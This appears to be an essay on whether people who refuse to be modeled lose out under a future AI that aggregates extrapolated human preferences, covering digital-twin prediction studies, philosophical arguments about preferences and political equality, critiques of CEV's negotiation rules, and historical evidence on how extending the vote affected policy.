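Outside medicine, researchers have given language models a lot of information about one person and tested whether the models answer new questions as that person would. These models are often called digital twins. In the best-known test, Joon Sung Park and colleagues built twins of about 1,000 people from two-hour interviews. The twins reproduced people's answers to a large social survey 85 percent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

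Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, point out that the data from that study are not public, and that nobody outside it can tell how much the interviews overlapped with the survey. In their own, harder test, they gave each digital twin one person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, reasoning, money and other topics. The same people then took part in 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes such as whether they would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. The table compares the twins with simpler ways to predict the same answers.

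| Information used | Accuracy | Correlation with the real person |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| A language model's general knowledge | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| The same, plus 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| The same, plus answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error, with the error expressed as a share of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 7, the twins were off by about 1.5 points on average, and random answers by about 2.2. Adding the hundreds of extra answers to the demographic facts improved accuracy by so little that the gain could have been chance. The correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers than others also had twins that gave higher answers than other twins. A correlation of 0.197 is weak, about the same as the one between height and intelligence.

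### Why accuracy can be high when correlation is low

Suppose nearly everyone answers 4, 5 or 6 on that seven-point scale. A model that always predicts 5 is off by at most one point for those people, so its accuracy for them is at least 0.83, even though its predictions don't distinguish one person from another.

Peng and colleagues give a contrasting example. One person rates her lack of control over her life at 2 and another rates his at 4. With demographic facts alone, a model might predict 3 for both. With full information, it might predict 3 and 5. Each prediction is still off by one point, so accuracy has not improved, but the model now correctly ranks the second person above the first.

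A high accuracy score may therefore depend little or not at all on information about the individual. Ahn and colleagues tested this by comparing language models with a rule that predicts each person will give the average of other people's answers. The rule did better in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. In one of them, it was 92.6 percent as accurate as people repeating their own answers, while the twins were 89 percent as accurate. Without the same comparison, a figure like Park's 85 percent is hard to interpret.

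The average answer in these tests corresponds to a guarantee's default for typical needs. If survey answers are any guide to needs, a default set at the average would fit people slightly better than one based on today's twins. The comparison is imperfect because survey questions are more often about opinions than about noise or food. An AI can also work out the average only if enough other people are willing to answer.

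The twins mostly missed preferences about particular things. A general tendency to give higher or lower answers to almost every question explained little. Most of the stable differences between people were specific to one question, as when someone likes jazz more than most people but likes cilantro less. The twins recovered about a tenth of these specific differences, while a person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58 percent. This favors refusers who leave instructions, since the AI would probably learn more by asking Amir once about his lighting than by inferring his preference from 500 other facts about him.

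Results also varied by topic. The twins recovered about a quarter of the stable, question-specific differences on ten questions about which policies people supported, but less than 1 percent on the other 29 questions. This may be because the policy questions were closer to the information the twins already had about each person. But if the pattern holds more widely, today's models are better at predicting how people would vote than how they would like to live.

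### What unusual people gain

In *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026), two language models received profiles of 14,000 real participants in a European survey and answered 15 attitude questions on their behalf. The models' answers correlated 0.59 and 0.55 with the estimated typical answer for someone with the same profile, but only 0.28 and 0.26 with the actual person's answers. Real people's answers correlated 0.44 with the typical answer for their profile, so the models answered as if a profile determined a person's attitudes far more than it does.

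People with unusual preferences have the most to gain from a model, and even existing models can reduce their loss more than most people's. Suppose a model's predictions correlate 0.2 with what people want, both follow a bell curve, and the AI scales the predictions to minimize the average loss. For a person three standard deviations from the mean, the model moves the default about 0.12 standard deviations in her direction. Her loss falls from 9σ² to about 8.3σ², which is still over 90 percent of the original, while the average loss falls from σ² to 0.96σ².

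Real models may serve her worse than this. Peng and colleagues found that twins were more accurate for people with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance, and for people with more education and income. Some of this is expected, because predictions near the middle will be closer to people in the middle. But the twins also relied heavily on demographic facts, which affects unusual people in different ways.

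A model based on Ruth's church membership would probably predict, correctly, that she refuses blood. If she had privately decided to accept it, relying on the same prediction might lead to her death, whereas the guarantee would save her. A model based on Amir's autism might give him a quiet apartment, but it might also give one to an autistic neighbor who loves loud music. Such a model helps people whose unusual needs are typical of their group, but it may harm members whose needs differ from the rest of the group's.

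The twins' errors were also systematic. They rated individually targeted online advertising as less intrusive, and algorithms in hiring as more acceptable, than the real people did. The predictor that Earp and colleagues proposed would estimate how patients want others to make decisions for them, as well as which treatments they want. A model with the twins' bias might report that a refuser did not really mind being modeled, which is a reason not to let a model judge whether someone's refusal is sincere.

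### Would better methods help?

These results may reflect the limits of current methods more than the limits of what anyone could learn from the data. Ahn and colleagues gave a simple statistical method the same records that the twins had used. It explained 9 percent of the variation in how people differed from the average in one dataset and 15.4 percent in another, compared with 4.4 and 5.3 percent for the language model. The statistical method had the advantage of learning from other people's answers to the same question, but an AI that served most of humankind would have that advantage too.

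A very capable AI could also have much better data than a survey provides. It might watch someone for years, ask her thousands of questions, or, in the version Yudkowsky described, start from a complete reading of her brain state. None of these studies tested the strongest language models available by late 2026, let alone a system like that.

Greater general ability had not solved the problem by itself, however. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro told people apart less well than the older GPT-4.1. Further training on people's answers worsened the results in both cases that Ahn and colleagues examined. It made one model's answers about as varied as real people's, but the variation did not match the actual differences between people. This is some evidence against predictors that depend on further training, though the researchers trained each model on many people at once rather than on one person's writing.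 Even the simple statistical method recovered only about a quarter of the stable differences between people in the dataset where it did best.

More capable AI would improve the guarantee as well. If an AI learned that a certain hum keeps one person in fifty awake, it could make all ventilation silent, and Amir would sleep well without anyone knowing that the hum affects him. Each such improvement leaves less for an individual model to add. The model would still add something where people's needs conflict, and where a person cannot ask for what she needs because she is unconscious or has never imagined it.

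### Models that are not conscious

If the most accurate model of a person would be a conscious mind, an AI that avoids creating such minds will have to use cruder models, however capable it becomes. Yudkowsky accepted in 2004 that this might limit how well the AI could predict individuals. He still thought some prediction was possible, since he could imagine other people, at least roughly, without creating new people in his head. He also thought perfect prediction was impossible anyway, because quantum events make people's futures diverge.

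He hoped that predictions about humankind as a whole would remain reliable. An AI might be unable to predict what Ines would want and still be 99 percent confident that between 78 and 82 percent of people would agree on some proposal. If the errors about different individuals are independent, they mostly cancel out, and the typical error in an average over 10,000 people is a hundredth of the typical error for one person. Opinion polls depend on a similar effect.

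Errors that all the models share do not cancel out. In the 19 studies by Peng and colleagues, the twins' average answer differed from the average human answer by about 0.35 standard deviations, which made a large population of twins roughly as accurate as a poll of ten real people. Yudkowsky worried that a ban on conscious simulations might similarly bias the results in a consistent direction, or prevent the AI from predicting what people would decide about particular moral questions, such as which simulations are conscious. Ines refused to be modeled because she was concerned about that question, so the AI might be especially unreliable at predicting what people like her would conclude.

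If the AI never creates conscious models, even people who consent to modeling will get cruder models, so Ines will give up less by refusing. If it does create them, its models may be much more accurate and she may give up a great deal, but she will also have a much stronger reason to refuse.

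## What does a refuser lose by having no say in the shared future?

Under the guarantee, Ines eats well, has friends and is healthy, so even a perfect model of her could do little to improve her daily life. But she has no influence over what happens to space, most of which she wants left untouched. That wish is a world-regarding preference, meaning one about how things go beyond her own life, unlike her wish for good company, which is self-regarding.

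A guarantee can satisfy many people's preferences about their own lives at once, since two neighbors can each keep their bedrooms as warm as they like. But if one wants a galaxy left empty and the other wants the same galaxy full of cities, it cannot satisfy both. It may still happen to satisfy some preferences about the wider world. If Ruth wants nobody to go hungry, she gets her wish without having any say, because the guarantee feeds everyone.

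### Parfit's stranger

A guarantee of wellbeing would have to cover Ines's wish about space too if people were worse off whenever they didn't get what they wanted. Derek Parfit gave a well-known example against this idea in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined meeting a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease, feeling sympathy, and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. Much later, when he has forgotten the meeting, the stranger is cured. Parfit has gotten what he wanted, but he found it implausible that this makes his own life go better.

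Parfit also considered a narrower theory, which counts only desires about one's own life. But people build their lives around things outside them. Parfit described an exile who tried to give his children a good start and never learns that his mistakes as a parent helped ruin their lives. On the narrower theory, his own life has gone worse, because he wanted to be a good parent and failed. If Ines had campaigned for forty years to keep space wild, settling it might make her life less successful in the same way, even if she never heard about it. A guarantee that allowed for this would have to treat her better than someone who merely shared her opinion, and the AI would need to know which causes people had lived for.

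Parfit's wish could still be important, since the recovery mattered a great deal, mostly to the stranger. Ines could likewise accept that settling the galaxies would not harm her and still mind it more than anything that happens to her.

### Should wishes about other people's lives count?

Ronald Dworkin argued in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) that governments should leave some of these wishes out when they add up what people want. He distinguished personal preferences, which are about one's own enjoyment of goods and opportunities, from external preferences, which are about what goods and opportunities others get. Suppose a town can afford either a swimming pool or a theater, and some residents who never swim want the pool because they admire athletes. If the town counts their preferences, each swimmer benefits from his admirers' preferences as well as his own, which Dworkin called a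 form of double counting. He was more worried about hostile preferences. If some residents want people of another race to get less medicine, a total that includes this wish does not treat everyone as equals.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied in 1979 that the town would still be counting each person once. A man who wants the pool for someone else's sake has a preference like anyone else's, and ignoring it leaves him out of the count. This reply works well for the pool but is less convincing for the medicine, where the problem seems to be what people want rather than how often the town counts it.

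If Dworkin is right, refusers were never entitled to some of the influence they lose. Ruth might want nobody to receive a blood transfusion, including people who do not share her faith. An AI would not treat her unjustly by ignoring this wish, and it should ignore the same wish in people who had agreed to be modeled.

Ines's wish is harder to classify, because she doesn't mind who gets the galaxies as long as hardly anyone uses them. In a 1981 essay on equality, Dworkin put preferences like hers in another category, which he called impersonal. His examples included hopes for the advance of science and for the survival of beautiful things that one will never see. He thought a just society owes people nothing extra when such hopes fail, even if someone desperately wants there to be life on Mars and there is none. By the same reasoning, nobody owes Ines an empty universe, though others might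 still owe her a say in what happens to it.

Dworkin relied on individual rights to limit the damage from people voting on their external preferences. He did not propose to stop them from doing so, because a ballot shows what someone chose but not why. An AI with a model of every voter could separate personal preferences from external ones. If it counted only the personal ones, Ines would lose no influence over space by refusing to be modeled, because her neighbors' grand plans for the galaxies would not count either. But hardly anyone has a personal use for a distant galaxy. Once the AI had given people what they wanted for themselves, this rule would give it no way to decide what to do with nearly everything that was left.

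### Wishes that keep growing

A commenter on Arbital thought that growing wealth could satisfy people who want "happy, normal lives." The commenter added that, from an altruist's point of view, the really important preferences are about the world, and these compete for resources.

A contributor to *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* was more optimistic, arguing that the universe is big and people's "amoral" preferences tend to be about their own lives, so in most conflicts people could live in different ways. The two views are compatible because Ines's preference is a moral one. *CEV*, a utilitarian critique of extrapolated volition, gives more examples of ambitions that could conflict. Some people want to spread life through the universe regardless of suffering, some want to keep nature free of human interference, and others want to create new universes in laboratories because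 they think it would be cool.

*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies how advanced AI could affect the long-term future, compares how quickly returns diminish for self-interested and altruistic preferences. Returns usually diminish quickly for self-interested preferences, since a second house adds less to a person's life than the first. They diminish more slowly for altruistic preferences, and for some they do not diminish at all. To someone who wants to save lives, saving a thousand may matter a thousand times as much as saving one.

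How much a refuser loses by having no say depends on how her satisfaction grows with her resources. Suppose that with r units of resources her satisfaction is r/(r + 1), where 1 is complete satisfaction. If the guarantee gives her 99 units, she is 99 percent satisfied. Having a galaxy could add at most one percentage point, so she loses almost nothing even if everyone else gets a galaxy. If her satisfaction is instead proportional to r, a million times the resources would be a million times better for her, and under the same guarantee she would miss out on nearly everything she could have had.

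Self-regarding preferences are not always cheap to satisfy, and world-regarding ones are not always expensive.

| | Cheaply satisfied | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| About one's own life | A quiet apartment | A thousand years of bliss, then another thousand |
| About the wider world | One valley left wild | As much of space as possible left wild |

A guarantee could provide the apartment. The valley would need only a little goodwill from other people, because they have plenty of other valleys. But no fixed minimum can satisfy the person who always wants another thousand years, even though she wants them only for herself. Forethought also mentions people who might want galaxies as collector's items, or larger works of art than a rival has.

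Such people may not be rare. By Forethought's figures, the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 percent of that income. They may be saving the rest to give away later, but great wealth doesn't seem to quickly satisfy everything people want for themselves.

### One vote among eight billion

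An ordinary vote gives some idea of how much influence one person might have on CEV, though CEV is not an ordinary vote. Suppose about eight billion people vote on whether to leave all the galaxies within reach untouched. Ines's vote changes the result only if everyone else is evenly split. If every level of support from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely, the chance of this is about one in eight billion. If only levels from 45 to 55 percent are possible, and all are equally likely, the chance rises to about one in 800 million. If nine people in ten are known to favor settlement, the chance is practically zero.

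But the stakes are enormous. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* puts the number of galaxies that humanity could affect at 20 billion. A one in eight billion chance of deciding what happens to all of them is worth 2.5 galaxies on average, or 25 in the close vote. If Ines cares equally about every galaxy, that is a huge amount to give up to avoid being modeled.

But the average is an odd basis for her decision, because her vote would almost certainly change nothing. It should move her only if she values a tiny chance of saving every galaxy as much as the certainty of saving two or three. Forethought notes that this reasoning can seem fanatical. Someone who values resources in strict proportion to their quantity would give up a guaranteed utopia in our solar system for a 0.001 percent chance of an ideal future across the universe, even if losing the gamble meant extinction.

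Extrapolated volitions might also have more influence on some questions than on others. Arbital refers to Nick Bostrom's "parliamentary model," in which each participant has a limited amount of influence and can use much of it on one decision. A small minority that strongly opposed cruelty to animals could then prevent it, because few others would gain much from hurting animals. Ines could use all her influence on space, but people who want to settle the galaxies would use much of theirs on it too. She would therefore lose less by having no say about space than an animal-rights activist would lose by having no say about cruelty to animals.

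### Twelve stars each

An AI could also divide up space and let people do what they like with their shares. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, or more than 12 for each of eight billion people. An equal share of the 20 billion galaxies would be 2.5 galaxies. This is also the average value of Ines's vote when nobody could predict the result, since both calculations divide the whole prize by the number of people.

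Equal shares are only one way to divide the future. The commenter on Arbital imagined a rich person who wants influence to be proportional to what people have now, and a parent of many children who wants future generations to count. Forethought warns that under equal shares, many resources might go to people who have no use for them, waste them or use them to do harm.

Amir would have no use for his 12 stars. The sun gives off something like 20 trillion times as much power as humanity now consumes, but a good wall would make his bedroom as quiet as 12 such stars could. If he loses them by refusing, he may never notice. The woman who maps her drowned village might not notice either, since her project ends when the map is finished.

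A share is worth more to people who can trade it. Forethought gives the example of a majority that wants a pleasant life of a familiar kind and a minority that wants as much happiness in the universe as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies, and each would have nearly everything it wanted. With a share of her own, Ines could make similar trades. Suppose a dozen people care only about nearby stars, and each would trade 2.5 distant galaxies for one more star in the Milky Way. By giving up 12 stars, Ines could protect 30 galaxies in addition to her own 2.5. She would have to give up more if people who wanted to fill those galaxies were also offering trades. But a guarantee of health, safety, company and comfort gives her no stars or galaxies to trade.

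How much she loses also depends on what she wants. If she only wants some wilderness to exist somewhere, she can probably do without a share, because among eight billion people somebody else is likely to leave a galaxy alone. If every untouched galaxy matters equally to her, she loses 2.5 galaxies, or 32.5 with the trades. Even 2.5 galaxies is a vast region, but it is only one eight-billionth of what she hoped to protect. If, as she first put it, anything short of a mostly untouched universe is a failure, her share is useless to her. Forethought points out that on some environmentalist views, settling other star systems is a moral catastrophe however people divide them up. Someone with such a view needs the general decision to go her way, and one vote will hardly ever change it.

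Ines could have more influence by persuading others than by being modeled herself. Refusing doesn't stop her from writing and speaking, and convincing two people who had agreed to be modeled would more than replace her own vote. Persuasion would matter less if the AI extrapolated everyone thoroughly, working out what they would think after hearing all the arguments. The AI would then take into account a good argument for leaving space alone whether or not Ines ever made it. She would make a difference only if people's considered views depended on where they started.

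### A separate world for everyone

If people cannot agree on one future, perhaps they could each have their own. Yampolskiy (2019), a computer scientist, assumed that AI would eventually learn individual people's values accurately. To avoid having to combine those values, he proposed giving every person a simulated universe. Roko (2024) suggested something similar in *The ELYSIUM Proposal*, where each person would have an AI advocate and a private utopia based on their extrapolated volition. In the discussion that followed, Roko said that people would control "non-overlapping places."

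A refuser would have no such advocate, but the AI could give them an empty world and follow their instructions about it. Amir might like this very much. He could have silence without asking anyone to turn off the courtyard music, and he could visit other people when he felt like it.

Ines would gain less because simulated worlds run on physical computers, and people with open-ended preferences would keep wanting more of these worlds. She could have a perfect simulated wilderness of her own while the others used up the real one to build more computers.

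Ines might also object to what people did inside their worlds. Roko expects that most people, given the resources, would want a world full of other people with themselves at the top, and that an AI would create inhabitants who consented to this. He regards this as a mild harm, but points out that a ban would deprive those inhabitants of lives they would have enjoyed. Ines refused to be modeled because she didn't want an AI to create and delete a conscious being on her account, so it would matter to her if an AI created billions of minds designed to look up to someone.

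Her preference is about what happens to those minds, so she would not get what she wants by never having to see them or by not knowing what happens to them, just as Parfit would not have gotten his wish by forgetting the stranger.

Roko acknowledged that preferences about the whole universe are a difficulty, though he thinks they are weaker than the desire for a place of one's own. That is probably true of most people. For the others, he suggested that anyone could stop an activity in another person's world by giving up as many resources as it uses. Both sets of resources would then be destroyed. If all shares were equal, Ines could shut down at most one other person's world by giving up everything she had, and about eight billion worlds would carry on as before. Thomas Cederborg, a critic of the plan, replied that ten people with modest needs could use this rule to wipe out nine people they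 disliked. This is one of several ways other people's preferences could endanger a refuser.

Separate worlds would also need some shared rules. Roko's plan forbids unwanted torture, for example, and he thought that AI-assisted negotiation might settle the details when the system was set up. Those rules would determine how people may treat the minds they create, which is what Ines cares about most after space. If only people with advocates took part in the negotiation, she would have her own world but no say in the rules for the others.

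### Is a say valuable in itself?

For most refusers, then, a vote would be almost useless for changing the future, but several political philosophers think having one matters for other reasons.

Niko Kolodny, in his two-part article *Rule Over None* (2014), accepted that one voter among millions has almost no influence, and he doubted that people have a claim to get their way in politics. He argued that they can object instead to being beneath someone else. A servant with a kind master may have everything he needs and still be beneath that master. When everyone has an equal opportunity to influence the decisions that bind them all, nobody stands above anyone else in this way. On Kolodny's view, a refuser could live comfortably under a guarantee and still have a serious complaint about her position.

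Charles Beitz, in *Political Equality* (1989), holds that fair political procedures are ones that nobody could reasonably reject. One good reason to reject a procedure is that it publicly marks some people as worth less than others. Thomas Christiano's *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) adds that people are biased judges of each other's interests, because they see the world from their own position. He also thinks that everyone has an interest in being at home in the world, and that equal votes let people see that their society treats them as equals. His point about bias is partly about results, since a person with a vote can correct other people's mistakes about her. The interest in being at home applies to Ines even if she could never change a decision, because she would live under a sky that other people had filled according to their own ideas.

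Richard Arneson rejected this approach in *Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just* (2004). A vote is a small amount of power over other people, and he argued that nobody has a right to such power unless giving it to them leads to good results, above all the protection of everyone's rights. If an AI would protect people just as well without counting Ines, she loses nothing she was entitled to. This argument has some force against her, because she wants to stop billions of people from using the galaxies. But the people who want to settle the galaxies are also asking for power over her future, so Arneson's test applies to them too.

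Extrapolation may not give anybody a say. The AI predicts what a consenting person would want after a great deal of thought and counts that prediction. She does not debate, compromise or vote, and she may not recognize the predicted wishes as hers. If a say is valuable because people decide things together, those who agree to be modeled do not get that either, so the refuser misses nothing. If, as Kolodny thinks, it is valuable because it means nobody ranks below anyone else, the refuser is still worse off than her neighbors, because their predicted wishes count and hers do not.

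It also seems to matter that Ruth chose to refuse. A citizen who stays home on election day cannot complain that voters have more say than she does, and Ruth could presumably change her mind and let the AI model her. But it also matters what people have to do to be counted. Until 1829, a Catholic elected to the British Parliament could not take his seat without swearing an oath that contradicted his faith. He could have sworn it, but few people now would say he had excluded himself. Ruth would be in a similar position if the AI counted only people whose minds it had examined. The analogy is imperfect, because Parliament used the oath to keep Catholics out, while the AI would examine people's minds to count them.

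The AI could avoid this problem by letting refusers vote. Ruth could state her wishes about the shared future, and the AI could add them to everyone else's extrapolated wishes without predicting anything about her. The AI would have corrected her neighbors' mistakes but not hers, and some neighbors might find it unfair that her first thoughts counted as much as their considered ones. For Kolodny and Beitz, giving her a vote would probably remove most of the objection to her position. Voting would work best for broad questions that people can already understand, such as whether to leave most of space alone. Over the following million years, the AI might face many decisions that nobody could explain to Ruth or Ines well enough for them to vote.

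## Would the people who are counted protect those who are not?

If the AI does not let Ruth vote, anything she gets beyond the guarantee depends on how much other people's extrapolated volitions favor her. So does the guarantee itself, if those volitions can change it. CEV relies on the same goodwill to protect every being it leaves out. The debate about whether goodwill is enough has mostly concerned animals and future digital minds, and only some of it applies to a person who chose to stay out.

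### Who belongs in the extrapolation base

Arbital limits the extrapolation base to people who are alive now and argues that animals do not need to be in it. If it is right to protect animals, people who knew more and had thought longer would want to protect them, and the AI would act on that. If such people would not want to, putting animals in the base would have made a mistake permanent.

Programmers could use the same argument to justify extrapolating only themselves, so Arbital adds a political one. People disagree about animals, and programmers who want to be fair have no reason to build one side's view into the system. Anyone who cares about animals can spend some of their own influence on protecting them. Living people, unlike dead ones such as the physicist Leo Szilard, can also support the project, tolerate it or get angry about it, so "everyone alive" is an obvious place to draw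 the line.

Babies and uncontacted tribes cannot support or oppose the project either, but Arbital includes them. Its informal rule is that the builders should try not to be jerks, and ignoring living people because they are powerless seems worse than ignoring the dead. These people will also live in the future the AI shapes, and their relatives might take offense if the AI left them out. Including them also keeps the boundary simple.

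The reasons for leaving animals out hardly apply to Ruth. Nobody doubts that she matters, her extrapolated wishes would probably be no stranger than her neighbors', and she can complain. The reasons for including powerless people fit her better, since she will live in that future too and her sister may well take offense if she is left out. But Arbital includes people by extrapolating their wishes. Unlike a baby, Ruth can object to this and does, so a programmer who modeled her in order to include her would go against the wish she had expressed most clearly.

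Her complaints will also matter more before the AI exists than afterward. A commenter on Arbital suggested that if the aim is to avoid conflict, the builders should give each person enough influence that they have no reason to stop cooperating. By that standard, refusers could get good terms while the builders still needed their support, and perhaps nothing once the AI was running.

Arbital considers the possibility that 90 percent of humankind, even after extrapolation, would want a world in which they could create artificial people and hurt them. As a safeguard, the AI would separately extrapolate the people who contributed to the project and let them accept or reject everyone's volition as a whole. If they rejected it, the AI would start again without anyone who, given unchecked power, would neither consult other people's volitions nor care about their welfare. Extrapolating this smaller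 group would suit refusers well, but the AI would do so only if the contributors found the first result intolerable. They might tolerate a future that was wonderful for nearly everyone and rather poor for refusers.

### Extrapolating only men

In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret wants the base to include every being that can feel. He asks readers to imagine an AI that extrapolates only men's values, or only those of the chief executive of the company that built it. After long reflection, men might want to give women's interests the same weight as their own. Most people would still reject the plan, because men might not want that, and women would then have nothing else to rely on. Moret thinks animals and future digital minds are in the same position under CEV.

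He also finds a tension in the case for leaving animals out of the base. If including their strange wishes could spoil the result for humans, then being in the base affects what the AI does, and animals cannot expect to do equally well outside it. This seems right, and it applies to refusers as a group, although one refuser among eight billion would change very little.

Moret expects that humans outside the base would do better than animals. People care most about those who are close and similar to them, and refusers would be the cousins and neighbors of people in the base. He treats factory farming as evidence of how people behave toward beings outside their circle, and says that extrapolating only men would look more dangerous if men had treated everyone else the way people treat farmed animals. Humans can also say that they are suffering and try to stop it, whereas someone could easily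 copy a suffering digital mind and leave it running.

A woman whom the AI left out of the base because of her sex would have a stronger complaint than Ruth, who could join whenever she liked. But if the people in the base would neglect outsiders, they would neglect Ruth too, even though she chose to stay out.

Moret's proposal would give Ines part of what she wants without counting her. New digital minds would be counted as soon as they existed and would strongly oppose their own suffering, so nobody else would have to speak for them. But to count all these beings, the AI would have to build detailed models of them, including animals such as squirrels. Ines fears that such models are conscious. If she is right, the AI would create an enormous number of extra minds to be fair to the existing ones.

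### How a small, cruel group could get its way

Some people may want to harm others, rather than merely neglect them. Arbital recommends the parliamentary model because a small group with strong feelings could use it to protect animals. But the model would also help a small group that wanted to be cruel. Thomas Cederborg, the critic of Roko's plan for separate worlds, explains why in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023).

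In this version of CEV, each person has a delegate who perfectly represents their extrapolated wishes, and the delegates vote on what the AI should do. They have to negotiate as if a random draw will settle the vote, so an option with 1 percent of the votes seems to have a 1 percent chance of winning. No draw takes place. The rule exists to protect minorities, because without it a narrow majority could do whatever it liked to everyone else. But it also makes the delegates expect something like a randomly chosen dictator if negotiations fail.

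A commenter on Cederborg's post suggested a small example with five people, one of them a sadist, and a choice between cake and spanking. Suppose four people want cake for everyone, and the fifth wants to spank the other four. Cake is worth +1 to each of the four, a hard spanking −10 and a mild one −1. If the fifth delegate votes for hard spankings, the others have to act as if these had a one in five chance of happening, so they expect:

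(4/5 × 1) − (1/5 × 10) = −1.2

The fifth delegate then offers to vote for mild spankings if everyone else will. The others agree because −1 is better than −1.2, and mild spankings win unanimously. In an ordinary vote, cake would have won four to one.

The deal also requires the sadist to prefer a guaranteed mild spanking to a small chance of a hard one. Cederborg makes the same assumption about his own example, a tiny group of fanatics who sincerely believe that everyone else deserves to suffer as much as possible. The fanatics give up the worst punishment in return for a lesser one for everyone. The lesser punishment can still be horrifying, because the AI only has to be able to think of something far worse.

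In 2023, Yudkowsky added a note to the Arbital page with a numerical example of the problem. In it, 1 percent of people want to create Hell for everyone but themselves, all the others would create Heaven for everyone, and Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good. The delegates of the 99 percent expect (0.99 × 1) − (0.01 × 100) = −0.01, slightly worse than nothing, so they would let the 1 percent take the entire future and leave them with nothing, as long as there was no Hell. If Hell were 1,000 times as bad as Heaven is good, they would expect about −9 and accept a future nine times as bad as Heaven is good.

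Yudkowsky agreed with Cederborg that this was more than enough reason not to start from a random dictator. He added that anyone who could not reliably spot the problem, potentially including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV. He also said that humans of ordinary intelligence probably should not have tried to implement it anyway.

A refuser would be in even more danger in such a parliament, because she would have no delegate. The four people who want cake resist the sadist because he wants to spank them. If a sixth person has no delegate, the four can offer her to the sadist and keep their cake. They might be too kind to do that, but even kind people might give up one stranger to escape a one in five chance of something terrible.

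### A veto that requires no model

Cederborg thinks the problem arises whenever an AI does what a large group wants, not only with random dictators. Billions of other people decide which preferences about a person the AI will act on, and that person has almost no influence over the decision. He proposes that the AI ignore any preference about a person, whom he calls Steve, unless the preference shows concern for Steve's wellbeing or Steve would approve of the AI taking it into account. The AI would then ignore the fanatics' wish to hurt Steve, so nobody would have to make a deal with them.

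The AI might need a model of Steve to know what he would approve of. If someone refuses to be modeled, the AI could treat her as vetoing anything others want done to her until she says yes. To apply this fixed veto, the AI would have to look into the minds of the people who want something done to her, but they have already agreed to be modeled.

The exception for concern is a problem for Ruth. People who want her to have a blood transfusion even if she refuses are concerned for her wellbeing. Fanatics who believe that punishment will save her soul think they are too. Cederborg expects a commonsense reading of the rule to exclude the fanatics, but that reading would not obviously exclude the people who want to give her blood. For refusers, the exception should probably cover only help that they can decline.

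A more basic limitation is that people often harm others without having any preferences about them. Amir's neighbors want music in the courtyard, and most of them have never thought about Amir. People who buy cheap meat generally don't want animals to suffer. The veto would stop others from targeting a refuser, but she would need the guarantee to protect her from the side effects of what they want.

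If Ines could veto anything that affects her, she would have far too much power. She alone could stop the settlement of space. Another refuser who wanted to live on a distant planet could veto leaving space empty, and the AI would then have no permitted course of action. A workable veto would have to be limited to something like a person's body, mind and home, so it would give Ines no say about the galaxies.

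The veto would also do little for the artificial minds Ines worries about. In one of Cederborg's examples, the AI punishes a person by creating 10¹⁵ minds that she will care about and then tormenting them. The veto would block this because the torment is meant to hurt her. But it would not stop someone who had never heard of Ines from tormenting artificial minds for his own amusement.

### What happened when more people could vote

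History provides some evidence about how well voters look after people who cannot vote. This evidence applies to CEV only by analogy, because the AI would count what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Such people might be kinder than actual voters.

Women gained the vote at different times in different American states between 1869 and 1920. Miller (2008), in *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History*, compared the timing of suffrage laws with changes in legislators' votes, public spending and deaths. Soon after women gained the vote, local spending on public health rose sharply and paid for door-to-door hygiene campaigns. Child mortality fell by 8 to 15 percent, or about 20,000 deaths a year nationwide. Deaths declined only from infectious diseases that hygiene can prevent, so a broader cause, such as rising incomes, is less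 likely.

The children never gained the vote, but their mothers protected them, much as people in the base would, on Arbital's account, protect those outside it. Yet their fathers had already been voting and presumably loved them too, and the same spending had not followed. Some fathers may not have known how much hygiene mattered, which extrapolation could have corrected. Others may have cared more about something else. So it may matter a good deal for Ruth whether people like her sister, who understand her refusal, agree to be modeled.

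In 1921, Congress paid for similar work across the country under the Sheppard-Towner Act. The historian J. Stanley Lemons concluded that fear of women voters was the main reason it passed. Congress let the program lapse in 1929, after it had become clear that women did not vote as a bloc.

Brazil is an especially useful case because it gave more people a say without setting out to. In the early 1990s, nearly a quarter of Brazilian adults could not read or write a simple note, yet voters had to write a candidate's name or number on a paper ballot. Many left the ballot blank or made a mistake, and officials discarded their votes. The government then introduced voting machines that showed the candidate's photograph and warned people before they cast an invalid vote. It mainly wanted to count votes faster, and the head designer called the drop in discarded votes a surprise.

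The government did not have enough voting machines for the whole country in 1998, so it used them only in municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters. Fujiwara (2015), in *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health*, compared municipalities on either side of this cutoff and found that the machines reduced discarded votes by more than a tenth of total turnout. He then looked at state budgets. States with many voters in large municipalities got most of their machines in 1998, and the others got most of theirs in 2002. Health spending grew faster in the first group after the 1998 election and in the second group after the 2002 election.

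Fujiwara estimated that electronic voting machines gave an effective vote to about a tenth of Brazilian voters. This raised the share of state budgets spent on health care by 3.4 percentage points, and health spending rose by 34 percent over eight years. The proportion of uneducated mothers who had more than seven prenatal visits rose by 7 percentage points, and low-weight births fell by half a percentage point. Better-educated mothers, who probably relied more on private care, saw no improvement. *Free or fair elections?*, another study of the machines' introduction, reports that they also made it harder to tamper with the count and relatively more attractive to vote twice, so some of the effect on policy may have come from changes in fraud.

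In the American South, officials used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from registering to vote until the Voting Rights Act of 1965 abolished the tests there. Black registration in the states that had used them rose from 33.8 percent in 1964 to 56.5 percent in 1968. *Valuing the Vote* (Cascio and Washington, 2012) compared the money these states gave their counties, mostly for schools, with what southern states without literacy tests gave theirs. In the states that had used the tests, a county gained about 5 percent more state money per person over the next decade and a half for every 10 percentage points of its population that was Black, or 12.4 percent more for the average county.

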